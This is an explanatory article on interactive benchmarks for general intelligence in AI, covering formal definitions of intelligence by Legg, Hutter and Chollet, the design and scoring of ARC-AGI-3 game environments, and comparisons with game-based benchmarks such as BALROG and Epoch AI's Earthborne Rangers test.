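# Interactive benchmarks for general intelligence in AI: how they are designed, how hard they are, and how their scores compare

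## What a test of general intelligence tries to measure

An interactive benchmark for general intelligence puts an AI system in an unfamiliar, game-like environment without instructions and measures how well the system works out the rules and the goal by acting. The best-documented example is ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Such tests came out of a long argument over what "intelligence" should mean in a machine and whether the tests then in use measured it at all.

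A benchmark is a set of problems with known good outcomes and a rule for scoring what a system does with them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress, because every team faces the same problems, other people can repeat the measurement, and a run costs little. Most benchmarks are static, meaning the system receives all the information at once and returns an answer. In an interactive benchmark, the system has to gather the information by acting and seeing the results.

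A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. This tends to happen eventually, and it may be because the systems have really improved, because developers have tuned them to the test, or because the hardest problems were too easy. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report that people at the upper end of ability could solve over 97% of the puzzles in the first ARC test without much effort, so that test could not distinguish a very able person from an exceptional one.

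### Skill at a single task

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world. Many researchers in the 1970s had expected such a machine to need planning, several kinds of learning and most other kinds of human thinking, because people use them all to play chess. Deep Blue needed very little of this. Its builders had learned how to make a chess program, and neither the program nor what they had learned carried over to anything except similar board games.

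The expectation rested on an inference that works for people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability that could also be used for many other things. A machine can play the same moves using a method that works only for chess. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable opponent, but Deep Blue would be useless until people modified it.

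Chollet describes two ways to give a machine skill at a task when it has little intelligence. Programmers can write their own knowledge of the task into it, or they can give it unlimited practice data. To illustrate the second way, he imagines a lookup table that stores situations together with good responses and treats each new situation like the nearest stored one. With enough data, the table could play any video game just by matching cases. He sees something similar in OpenAI Five, a system for the team game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

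Suites of Atari games test many tasks instead of one, but Chollet objects that the developers still know every game in advance and can prepare for each. He wants a test to measure success on tasks that neither the system nor its developers have met before, which he calls developer-aware generalization.

### Legg and Hutter: success across all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter began with the psychologists. They collected dozens of definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

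$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, which is anything that chooses its next action based on the history so far (its observations, rewards and past actions). The environment $\mu$ sets the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the history. The reward is a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. It replaces an explanation of the goal, as food does when training an animal. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The result, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the agent's universal intelligence.

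The remaining symbol, $K(\mu)$, is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight with every extra bit, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1 in 1,024 and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter need a weighting like this because they can't take a plain average over infinitely many environments. They chose this one to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

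The formula ranks machines differently from skill tests. It gives Deep Blue a very low score, because chess has little weight and the machine gets almost no reward in any other environment. It gives a higher score to a crude program that records which actions have tended to bring a reward after which observations, because such a program can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

However, nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest one for its job requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter accept this and offer the formula as a definition, leaving the practical test for later. Four years later, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) still described the quantity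 as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the value but cannot establish how close it has come.

The weighting has also been criticized on principle. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the mathematics. Chollet objects to a single absolute scale because, he argues, human thought is broad but specialized. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. Legg and Hutter concede that they do not know how high a human would score on their measure, which makes it harder to use for comparing machines with people. Chollet's answer is to measure intelligence only over the range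 of tasks that people can handle.

### Chollet: how efficiently a system acquires skill

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. In a slightly simplified notation, his formula reads:

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

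The average is taken over the tasks $T$ in a chosen scope. For each task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value placed on reaching that level. $C$ is a possible course of training that brings the system to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability. If the system reaches the level only some of the time, these probabilities sum to less than 1, which lowers its score. The three quantities in the fraction are all defined relative to the shortest program that solves the task well enough, called the solution.

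Priors, $P$, are the share of the solution already present in the system's starting state. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts. Experience, $E$, is the total of the relevant information that is still new to the system at each step of practice. Repeating material adds nothing to $E$ once the system has learned all it can from it, but information that a slow learner has not yet absorbed is counted again each time it appears.

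Generalization difficulty, $GD$, measures how far the real test is from practice. It is the share of the solution that remains to be written, given the system's starting state and the shortest program that did perfectly in practice. (Chollet describes it as the share "explained" by these, but his formula gives the unexplained share, and only that reading fits his argument.) He illustrates the idea with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled false and 0.15 true. The rule "true if above zero" is short and fits both points, but it fails on −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right.

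Chollet's warning is compatible with Legg and Hutter's preference for simplicity. They apply Occam's razor to hypotheses about how the environment works, while his warning is about the shortest set of instructions for behaviour, which omits everything that past situations did not require.

An invented example shows how the fraction works. Two systems, A and B, learn a puzzle game whose solution is 1,000 bits long. Both start with 200 of those bits, so $P$ is 0.2, and $GD$ is set at 0.5 for both. Each round of practice offers up to 20 bits that the player still lacks. System A absorbs all 20, so it has the whole solution after 40 rounds and 800 bits of experience, or 0.8. System B absorbs only 5 bits a round, so it needs 160 rounds and just under 3,200 bits of experience, or about 3.2. Both now play equally well and would get the same score on a test of final skill. But Chollet's fraction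 gives 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5 for A and 0.5 / (0.2 + 3.2), or about 0.15, for B.

Suppose a programmer writes the finished solution into a third system. It plays perfectly without practice, but it starts with nothing left to work out, so its generalization difficulty is zero and so is its score. Deep Blue is roughly this kind of system for chess.

Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, depends on shortest programs, and nobody can compute either one exactly. In practice, it provides a way to compare two systems fairly, which is to give them tasks that both can learn, make sure they start from similar priors, and see which needs less experience to reach a fixed level of skill. The condition on priors is hard to meet because a model trained on a large part of the internet does not obviously start with priors similar to a person's.

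The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) also questions Chollet's definition itself. It doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skill, while granting that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful. His formula counts only information, so a machine that learns from very few examples by using a huge amount of electricity scores well on it. He notes this limit, and says that one could reasonably count computation, time, energy or risk as well.

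### Core Knowledge and the grid puzzles

If a fair test requires shared priors, its designers have to say which ones. Chollet took his list from the theory of Core Knowledge in developmental psychology, which holds that people come equipped with a few basic systems of ideas:

- Objects hold together, persist when out of sight, and affect one another by contact.
- Some objects are agents, which pursue goals.
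- Small quantities can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

The test leaves out everything people learn later, including language, arrows and pictures of cats. Psychologists have not agreed on an exact list of innate ideas, which Chollet names as one of his test's weaknesses.

The test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus of 2019, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test-taker gets a new input grid and must build the whole output grid, including its height and width. Grids measure at most 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours. Only an exact answer counts. Chollet originally allowed three tries, and the current rules allow two.

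Here is an invented puzzle in this style, with B for a blue cell, R for red and dots for empty cells:

```
Demonstration 1
. . . . R         . . . . R
B . . . R    →    . . . B R
. . . . R         . . . . R

Demonstration 2
. . .             . . .
. B .        →    . . .
. . .             . B .
R R R             R R R

Test
R . . . .
R . . . .    →    ?
R . . B .
```

The blue cell moves until it touches the red wall, so in the test it must move two cells to the left. The rules "move right" and "move three cells" would fit the first demonstration equally well, but the second demonstration rules out both.

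ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with the same format but rules that were harder to find, partly because simple search had worked too well on ARC-AGI-1. In a 2020 competition, the best single entry solved only 20% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but Chollet and colleagues report that 49% were each solved by at least one team. The successful teams mostly tried huge numbers of candidate programs. The newer puzzles combine several rules, require steps that each depend on the previous result, or make a rule depend on context. The invented puzzle would be more like these if it had four blue cells that pile up against one another, a green wall that repels them, and a small key in the corner to show which colour moves first.

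People take longer to solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles than ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports an average human time of about 30 seconds per puzzle for ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds for ARC-AGI-2. The earlier ARC-AGI-2 paper gives 2.7 minutes (about 160 seconds) for ARC-AGI-2, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

### What a static puzzle leaves out

When Chollet published the format, he recognized that a few tries per puzzle leave little room for guessing, testing and revising, which is how people often solve real problems. He sketched an alternative in which the test-taker could request new inputs, propose answers and receive feedback until it reliably got them right. The score would be the amount of feedback it needed. This test would be closer to his definition than the puzzles are, because it measures experience directly.

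The invented puzzle's author has already done some of the work for the test-taker. The author picked two demonstrations that together exclude the wrong rules, whereas a scientist, or a child with a new toy, has to find the telling experiment alone. The author also set the goal, which in every puzzle is to produce the missing grid. The test-taker then submits a single answer. The reasoning behind it may take many steps, but nothing outside the test-taker changes along the way, so a hasty step doesn't use up a move or close off an option.

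An interactive version might show the blue cell, the red wall and a few unlabelled keys. Nothing on the screen indicates that the aim is contact with the wall, which could instead be a danger. The player has to press a key, watch what happens, and decide whether to use the next press to test an idea or make progress. A poor choice can take several moves to correct.

Long before, psychologists had drawn a related distinction, which Legg and Hutter describe, between ordinary intelligence tests, which pose one-off problems, and "dynamic" tests, in which an examiner gives feedback after each attempt and observes how the person adapts. Dynamic tests never became well established with people because they take a lot of the examiner's time and are open to the examiner's bias. When the subject is a machine, software can act as the examiner. Legg and Hutter also draw on animal research to point out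 a remaining difficulty, which is that when nobody can tell the subject what the task is, the result does not separate learning what to do from being able to do it. A low score on an interactive test may therefore mean that the system could not plan, or that it planned well towards the wrong goal.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the systems that take it

ARC-AGI-3 accepts that entanglement on purpose. Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which has run public competitions on the puzzles since 2024 and now develops the tests. The third version replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games and doesn't tell players the objective. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper lists four abilities that the games should require: exploring, building a model of how the environment behaves, setting a goal, and planning and carrying out the steps to reach it. The benchmark measures efficiency by comparing the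 number of actions a system takes in an environment that is new to it with the number people take. Frontier AI systems scored below 1% when the benchmark appeared, but later systems scored far higher within months. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3*, a web page for the 2025 preview, promotes the benchmark as the first to measure human-like intelligence in AI. However, Chollet himself had pointed in 2019 to two earlier competitions, the Animal-AI Olympics and GVGAI, that tested AI agents on tasks or games they had not seen.

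Most of these systems are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Nearly all frontier models are now reasoning models. Unlike a base language model, which starts its answer immediately, a reasoning model first writes out a chain of intermediate steps, in which it can try an approach, check it and drop it. The length of these chains varies widely. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same puzzle.

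A model also needs software, called a harness, to connect it to a test. The harness supplies the prompt, passes along answers or actions, and may add memory, tools or a way of handling long histories. It can raise a score considerably without any change to the underlying model. A harness from the company Poetiq, which had Gemini 3 Pro refine its answers repeatedly, raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

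## How an ARC-AGI-3 environment is built

An ARC-AGI-3 player, whether a person or a model, sends an action to the environment and gets a picture back.

### One turn of play

The picture, called a frame, is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A person sees it as a small image in a browser. According to ARC Prize's *Game Schema*, a program receives it as JSON, a text format for data, with 4,096 whole numbers from 0 to 15 that give the colour of each cell. If the last action set something in motion, such as a block sliding across the screen, the environment returns several frames that form a short animation.

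The player then submits one action. ARC Prize's *Actions*, a page of the documentation for developers, lists these commands:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| ACTION1 to ACTION4 | Varies by environment; usually up, down, left and right |
| ACTION5 | Varies by environment; for example, rotates or attaches an object |
| ACTION6 | Selects one cell by its coordinates, like a mouse click |
| ACTION7 | Undoes the last action, in environments that allow it |
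| RESET | Restarts the level, or the whole environment if the player has not yet acted in this level |

Most environments use only some of these. Each reply lists the available actions, and ARC Prize warns developers that these can change between turns. ARC Prize added the undo command and made the display of available actions clearer in response to a trial in summer 2025. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that players wanted a way to step back and that too many could not tell which actions were valid.

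A player can know that an action is available without knowing what it does. If the player can select cells, the reply doesn't show which of the 4,096 cells will respond. In one environment, the program that won the trial's competition clicked nearly 350 times without result before it learned where to click.

Nobody tells the player what the objects are or what counts as winning. The official prompt for models includes the fact that they are playing a game, the goal of winning, and instructions for submitting an action. The player can be sure what the goal is only after reaching it, when the level ends and the next one begins. After a loss, the environment accepts only RESET.

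A short program generates the picture that the player sees. In its tutorial for developers, ARC Prize builds a toy environment in which coloured blocks appear at random and the player has to remove them all by clicking. When the player clicks a cell, the program checks whether a block covers it and, if so, deletes the block. Once no blocks are left, the program moves on to the next level. The player sees only coloured blocks and has to discover that clicking removes them and that the aim is to clear the screen.

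Nothing in an environment changes until the player acts. The designers made the games turn-based because they wanted to test reasoning, and real-time games would also test reflexes. In *Measuring AGI* (2025), a talk published by AI Engineer, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt said that the games would have no clock either. A person can study the screen for a minute, or a model can write thousands of words of reasoning, without using up a move. People and models can therefore be compared by their actions, but the games don't test situations in which waiting makes things worse. Players also can't learn just by watching, since every new frame requires an action.

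Even when play is turn-based, an agent must read the picture correctly. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, wrote partial solutions by hand for two of the trial environments and found that 80% of his code dealt with visual processing. He also showed a frame to ChatGPT, which described the scene well, but after a single action it reported changes that had not happened and missed some that had.

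ARC Prize argues that perception is not what limits frontier models. In a variant of the environment tr87, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no added harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. This result is good evidence that the format gives a model enough information to do well, but weaker evidence that models read the frames well unaided, because the harness let the model run its own code on earlier frames.

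### Four abilities at work in ls20

The public environment ls20 requires all four abilities that ARC-AGI-3 targets. The player moves around a map to bring a symbol to a target, but the symbol must first go through several transformations to match the target.

In the July 2025 version, as Sawtell-Rickson describes it, the symbol must match the target in colour, shape and rotation. The player changes the symbol by covering certain objects with their piece. A row of purple dots near the top of the screen shows how many steps remain. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the first level gives the player three lives. These details may differ in the current version, because ARC Prize updates environments without changing their names.

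A new player has to explore first, because they can't tell from the first frame which shape they control. Pressing a key may show them by moving one of the shapes. The press also uses up a step, so an attentive player learns that moves are limited. The player can also experiment by moving onto an unfamiliar object, which in ls20 may change the symbol.

Modelling means turning such observations into rules that predict what will happen next. For example, a player who sees the symbol change after visiting an object might propose the rule that every visit to that object turns the symbol by the same amount, and can test it with one more visit.

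Goal-setting may begin when the player notices that the symbol on the target looks much like the other one, but is rotated or coloured differently, and guesses that the two should match. Another clue is that reaching the target with the wrong symbol doesn't finish the level.

Planning and execution means finding a sequence of actions that leads to the goal and correcting it when something unexpected happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the symbol needs three quarter turns, the object that turns it is 10 moves away, and the target is 15 moves beyond that object. The player needs 29 moves: 10 for the first turn, 2 for each of the other two turns to step off the object and back on, and 15 to reach the target. If the level allows 40 moves and the player has already used 12 to explore, only 28 are left, one fewer than the plan requires.

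Replays show how a model can fail at different points in this chain. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the team went through 160 replays and reasoning records from two frontier models of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took ls20 for Breakout, the arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks, and scored 0%. Its mistake lay in its model of the environment, so good planning could not have saved it. (The standard test did not return GPT-5.5's reasoning, so ARC Prize took the record from a separate run.)

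Anthropic's Opus 4.7 got further in another environment, cd82. By its fourth step it had found that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth it had observed another key pour or dip paint. It never used these facts to infer the goal, which was to rotate the container correctly and use the paint to recreate a target in the top-left corner.

Both models scored below 1% on the benchmark, so their replays are more useful for illustrating the four abilities than for judging newer models. Only a replay shows which ability failed. ARC Prize's 2025 lists of abilities also included memory. The final list does not, although players still have to remember rules from one level to the next.

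### The design rules and their reasons

Like the grid puzzles, and for the same reason, environments may require only Core Knowledge priors. The paper now lists basic physics separately, covering gravity, momentum and bouncing. It no longer lists small numbers, which Kamradt still included in his 2025 talk. Objects are also easier to recognize when they move than in a still grid. Kamradt's example is a group of pixels that move together, which people see as one object.

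Designers may not use letters, numbers, recognizable pictures such as flowers or keys, or conventions such as green for "go". These would give part of the answer to anyone who already knew them, and models trained on internet text have learned many of them. The rule is hard to apply completely. For example, a row of dots that shrinks with every move is a video game convention. Sawtell-Rickson noticed that he understood it as a step counter without effort, and ChatGPT suggested that it might be a progress bar or health bar. Familiarity with video games therefore still gives people and models some advantage over a player who has only Core Knowledge.

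Every environment needs several mechanics, meaning rules about how its objects behave. ARC Prize's toy environment would fail this requirement because a player who understands the first level has nothing left to learn. Its five levels contain 1, 4, 9, 16 and 64 blocks, and the later ones only require more clicks. The designers want the difficulty of later levels to come from having to combine ideas from earlier ones.

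The environment ar25 starts with mirrored movement, then lets the player move the mirror's axis. Opus 4.7 identified the mirroring by its fourth step and completed the first level. It discovered the movable axis at step 227, but then wrongly inferred that the game had rules about punching holes.

The first level is deliberately easy because it takes the place of instructions. It should show the player the basics of interacting with the environment, and the designers accept that random play will sometimes complete it. But an easy win can reinforce a wrong idea of how the environment works. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. In the second level, which required matching shapes and pushing, it kept clicking the targets and never recovered.

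An environment must have at least six levels. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives no specific reason for this minimum, but having several levels gives designers room to introduce mechanics and then combine them. The public environment vc33 has seven levels, according to *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI, the ARC Prize Foundation Built a Game Studio*, a Push to Talk article that includes an interview with Kamradt. The paper's scoring formula is written for five levels, and the paper does not explain the difference.

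The designers also limited how long an environment should take. In 2025, on the preview page *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize asked the public for ideas for games that people could pick up in under a minute and play in 5 to 10 minutes. The final rule allows a session of about 20 minutes, although people can solve most environments in a few minutes.

Environments are named with short codes such as ls20 and vc33 because a descriptive name could give away the goal or the mechanics. They also have longer informal names, which ARC Prize keeps private, although Kamradt showed one of the first games under the name "Locksmith" in his 2025 talk. This was probably ls20, since the letters fit and ARC Prize later described that game's solution as "key combinations". If so, the name hinted at the solution, but this matters little for official scores, which exclude the public environments.

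### The novelty test and what it can miss

The designers also require each environment to differ from existing video games and from the environments they have already made. Otherwise a player could reuse an old strategy and would have little to learn. To compare two of their own environments, they ask whether a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs joined together. If $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of the separate programs and $L_{AB}$ is the length of the program that solves both, the environments are probably too alike when

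$$L_{AB} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,(L_A + L_B)$$

The reasoning is that a programmer can write shared rules once and reuse them. This applies the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity to programs that people can write and measure.

The threshold is very lenient, however. Suppose two environments each need a 300-line program, and the two programs share 240 lines. A combined program needs those 240 lines plus 60 more for each environment, or 360 in total. The limit is 300 lines, half the total length of the two separate programs, so the pair passes as sufficiently different even though the programs share 80% of their code.

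If all the programs were as short as possible, the test would reject almost no pairs. A program that solves both environments would have to be at least as long as the longer of the two individual programs. The limit is the average of their lengths, which is never more than the longer length. The test would therefore reject a pair only if both programs had the same length and a single program of that length could solve both environments.

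Real programs are usually longer than necessary, which makes it easier to replace two of them with one shorter program. For example, one short program that searches for a solution might replace two programs made up of long lists of moves. The test result then depends on how the programmers wrote the separate solutions as well as on how similar the environments are.

Two environments with identical rules could also pass the test if their graphics were very different. If 80% of each solution deals with reading the picture, as in Sawtell-Rickson's code, the two solutions may share only the remaining 20%. A person who had played one environment would still quickly understand the other.

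Environments can also have similar goals even if their solutions share little code. The player matches a symbol to a target in ls20, a pattern in ft09 and a set of heights in vc33, and recreates a target with paint in cd82. Someone who has played two of these will probably start the next one by looking for something to match, which reduces exploration and makes it easier to set a goal. The program test doesn't measure either effect.

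An experiment with harnesses suggests that some environments are much more alike than others. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using only ls20, ft09 and vc33, then tested those harnesses on the other public environments. With the same harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on the variant of tr87 but 0.0% on bp35. A strategy developed for three environments can carry over almost completely to a new one or be useless there. The novelty test doesn't measure these degrees of similarity, because it gives only a yes or no for each pair of environments.

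The program test does not compare environments with existing video games, so designers must rely on their own judgement to avoid resemblances. In the replays, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 repeatedly interpreted environments as known games, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. This shows that an environment with new rules can still look familiar. It doesn't prove that the designers copied anything, because the comparisons were mostly superficial and led the models to waste actions.

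### The studio

People designed the environments by hand, and ARC Prize set up its own game studio to make them. Kamradt told Push to Talk that ARC Prize had to hire eleven game developers. A lead developer defined and reviewed the process, and an engineer built tools to automate parts of it.

An environment goes through four stages:

1. **Specification.** The developer describes the idea in about half a page, and the team criticizes it before anyone starts building.
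2. **Internal.** The developer builds a prototype and colleagues play it.
3. **External.** People who have never seen the environment try to solve it. If it proves too hard, the developer reworks it.
4. **Done.** The environment is ready for ARC Prize to assign to the public set or one of the private sets.

Automated checks look for bugs and for environments that random play can beat.

ARC Prize first expected each developer to finish one environment before starting another. But ideas, programming and testing moved at different speeds, and the studio produced the most when each developer had three or four environments under way at different stages. Finding new ideas was often harder than programming them, and the data company Surge AI helped with early brainstorming. Kamradt found that management took more work than he had expected. Halfway through, the studio switched to variable pay. It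 also dismissed developers who proved unsuitable.

The team started with Unity, a commercial game engine. Kamradt called it "way overkill" for such small grids, and according to the paper it was also too heavy and slow for how quickly the designers wanted to revise their work. They replaced it with their own Python engine, which had to produce at least 1,000 frames per second. The speed matters for automated checks, some of which run for a million random steps. At 1,000 frames per second, that would take about 17 minutes if each step produced one frame.

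During the 2025 preview, ARC Prize told donors that each gift above $5,000 would pay for one new environment, which gives a rough idea of what building one by hand costs. ARC Prize advertised hundreds of environments at launch in *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), but the three sets listed in the paper contain a total of 135.

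## Other ways to obtain interactive tasks

ARC Prize pays developers to invent its environments. Designers of other benchmarks have used games that people already play, generated worlds with a program, built small worlds to test directly what a system has learned, or let AI systems play each other. GVGAI, the General Video Game AI competition, began in 2014 and scored agents on games the organizers had withheld from entrants.

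| Source of tasks | Novelty | Cost | Range of difficulty | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing games | Low for famous games, higher for obscure or very recent ones | Little design work, but long runs | Whatever the game offers, often wide | Finishing the game |
| Generated worlds | New layouts, same rules | One generator makes any number of levels | Set by parameters | Rises with the parameters, though this may only add length |
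| Purpose-built worlds with direct tests | New rules | Design by hand, but one world serves several tasks | Depends on the worlds | Perfect answers |
| Play against other systems | Usually familiar rules, changing opponents | Many matches between many models | Rises with the opponents | No fixed maximum |

### Existing games

A published game already has working rules, gradually increasing difficulty and experienced players to compare AI against. *BALROG* (2024) combined six game environments from research on reinforcement learning, which trains agents through rewards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the suite for a practical exercise and lists the environments from easy to hard: BabyAI, Crafter, TextWorld, BabaIsAI, MiniHack and NetHack.

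In 2024 models did reasonably well on the easier games in BALROG, but none came close to finishing NetHack, a long and unforgiving dungeon game. Every model would have scored zero on NetHack if only wins had counted, so BALROG uses a scale of partial progress built from data. Models did worse when they received images of the game.

Famous games are less useful as tests of exploration because players have written walkthroughs for them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed using only the picture on the screen. The game dates from 2004, and fans have described every town, opponent and item online. A model that has read these guides may know the goal and most of the route before it starts playing. It still has to read the screen and carry out a very long plan, so finishing the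 game is an achievement, but it is weak evidence that the model could have worked the game out alone. Researchers can't easily correct for the help, because they rarely know which guides were in the training data or how much of them the model remembers.

Choosing a very recent game reduces the problem for a while. The card game Slay the Spire 2 came out in March 2026, and *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* describes an evening's experiment with it, in which using the model cost about $100. GPT-5.6 Sol later beat one of the game's randomized daily challenges, although the model's training data ended before the game's release. However, the game is a sequel, so a model may have learned a great deal about it from material on the first game, and later models will probably have been trained on guides to the sequel too.

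Baba Is You is a 2019 puzzle game in which players change the rules by pushing around the words that state them. Knowing the basic rules is not enough to solve a level, though a written solution would be. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat the game's first stages. Migdał reran a benchmark based on the game when several new models appeared in August 2026 (*Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026). He doubted that a general index of model ability would measure the kind of intelligence that such abstract puzzles require.

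### An obscure board game

*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, introduced EBR-bench, a benchmark that instead uses a little-known board game, Earthborne Rangers. The game is about exploring a wilderness and is played almost entirely with cards. Models were unlikely to have memorized it. It also requires little spatial reasoning, so weak vision should not hold models back.

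In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays the first five in-game days of the campaign ten times. Each playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. The score is the number of objectives reached, out of 21, and the model has to discover what they are. Only the better of the last two playthroughs counts. The model knows this from the start, so it can use the first eight to experiment. It can also keep notes, which are its only way to preserve exact information when the software replaces a long history with a summary. Unlike in ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to find the rules, the model receives the rulebook, a map and a tool for looking up cards, and has to learn how to play well.

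Playing well depends largely on avoiding fatigue, the game's form of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while a random player takes 3.5 and gets about 5.3 rounds. At the launch in July 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 took 2.1 per round and got about 7.7 rounds. They often pursued objectives before dealing with the creatures and obstacles that were causing the fatigue.

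The models also explored too little. Players build a 24-card deck before each playthrough, and Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles give 32 broad types of deck. Each model used its favourite type in at least half of its practice games, and one model tried no other type.

Scores stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 objectives that one experienced player reached. A strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, which suggested that the models had trouble applying good advice as well as finding it. A more explicit guide later helped them more, which weakens that evidence.

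One expert was also too few for a reliable comparison. In July and August 2026, Epoch AI recruited 15 people to play the game through an interface built on the same engine, with access to the same information as the models as far as possible. Two dropped out. The other 13 had varying experience with the game, and the best reached all 21 objectives. Epoch AI paid $30 an hour for up to 60 hours each, so the study could have cost $27,000 before bonuses. The participants came from the developers' personal and professional networks, so their average is at best a rough guide to how people in general would do.

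OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, then got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, the profile page of one of the benchmark's developers. It had found a card that lets a player bypass much of the fatigue and travel. Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure broad learning, not whether a model could find "one weird trick". The ban is debatable because the best human player had used the same card, and noticing that a card is far too strong is part of learning a game. The people also played before the ban, so their scores come from a slightly different game than the one new models play. According to Epoch AI, frontier models now score above the median person on average and sometimes match the best.

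A high score does not by itself show that a model learned from practice, since a stronger model may start out better. To measure learning, Epoch AI also does a separate run of only two playthroughs, in which the model must score immediately, and subtracts that result from the result of the full run. In July the difference was negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the full run in one setting, and other frontier models had gained two or three. People can't forget the game and start again, so for them Epoch AI subtracts the score on their first two playthroughs from the score on their last two. This may exaggerate their learning, because they knew that the early playthroughs did not count.

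Epoch AI hired an outside auditor, Generality Labs, which called the game tasks "extremely well constructed" but concluded that the setup made it harder for models to show what they could learn. The auditor suggested, among other changes, forcing models to reorganize their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined that suggestion because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure.

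### Worlds generated by a program

Once someone has written a program that generates game levels, making new ones takes almost no work. NetHack, first released in 1987, creates a new dungeon for every game, so players can't memorize a map. Procgen, a collection of simple arcade-style games that OpenAI released in 2019, also generates its levels. Researchers could train an agent on some levels and test it on others to see whether it had learned to play or had only memorized the training levels.

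However, a new level usually has the same rules as the old ones. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares 19 benchmarks, partly on whether the test environment differs from the one used for learning. It says the two differ in Procgen but not in NetHack, even though NetHack's dungeons vary from game to game. This is probably because Procgen keeps training and test levels separate, while a NetHack agent is trained and tested on dungeons from the same source.

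Designers control difficulty through the generator's settings, such as the size of a maze or the number of locked doors. They can raise a setting step by step and see where a system begins to fail. But some settings only make a level longer. Doubling the length of a maze's corridors adds moves but requires no new idea, whereas locking a key behind another door forces the player to work out which door to open first.

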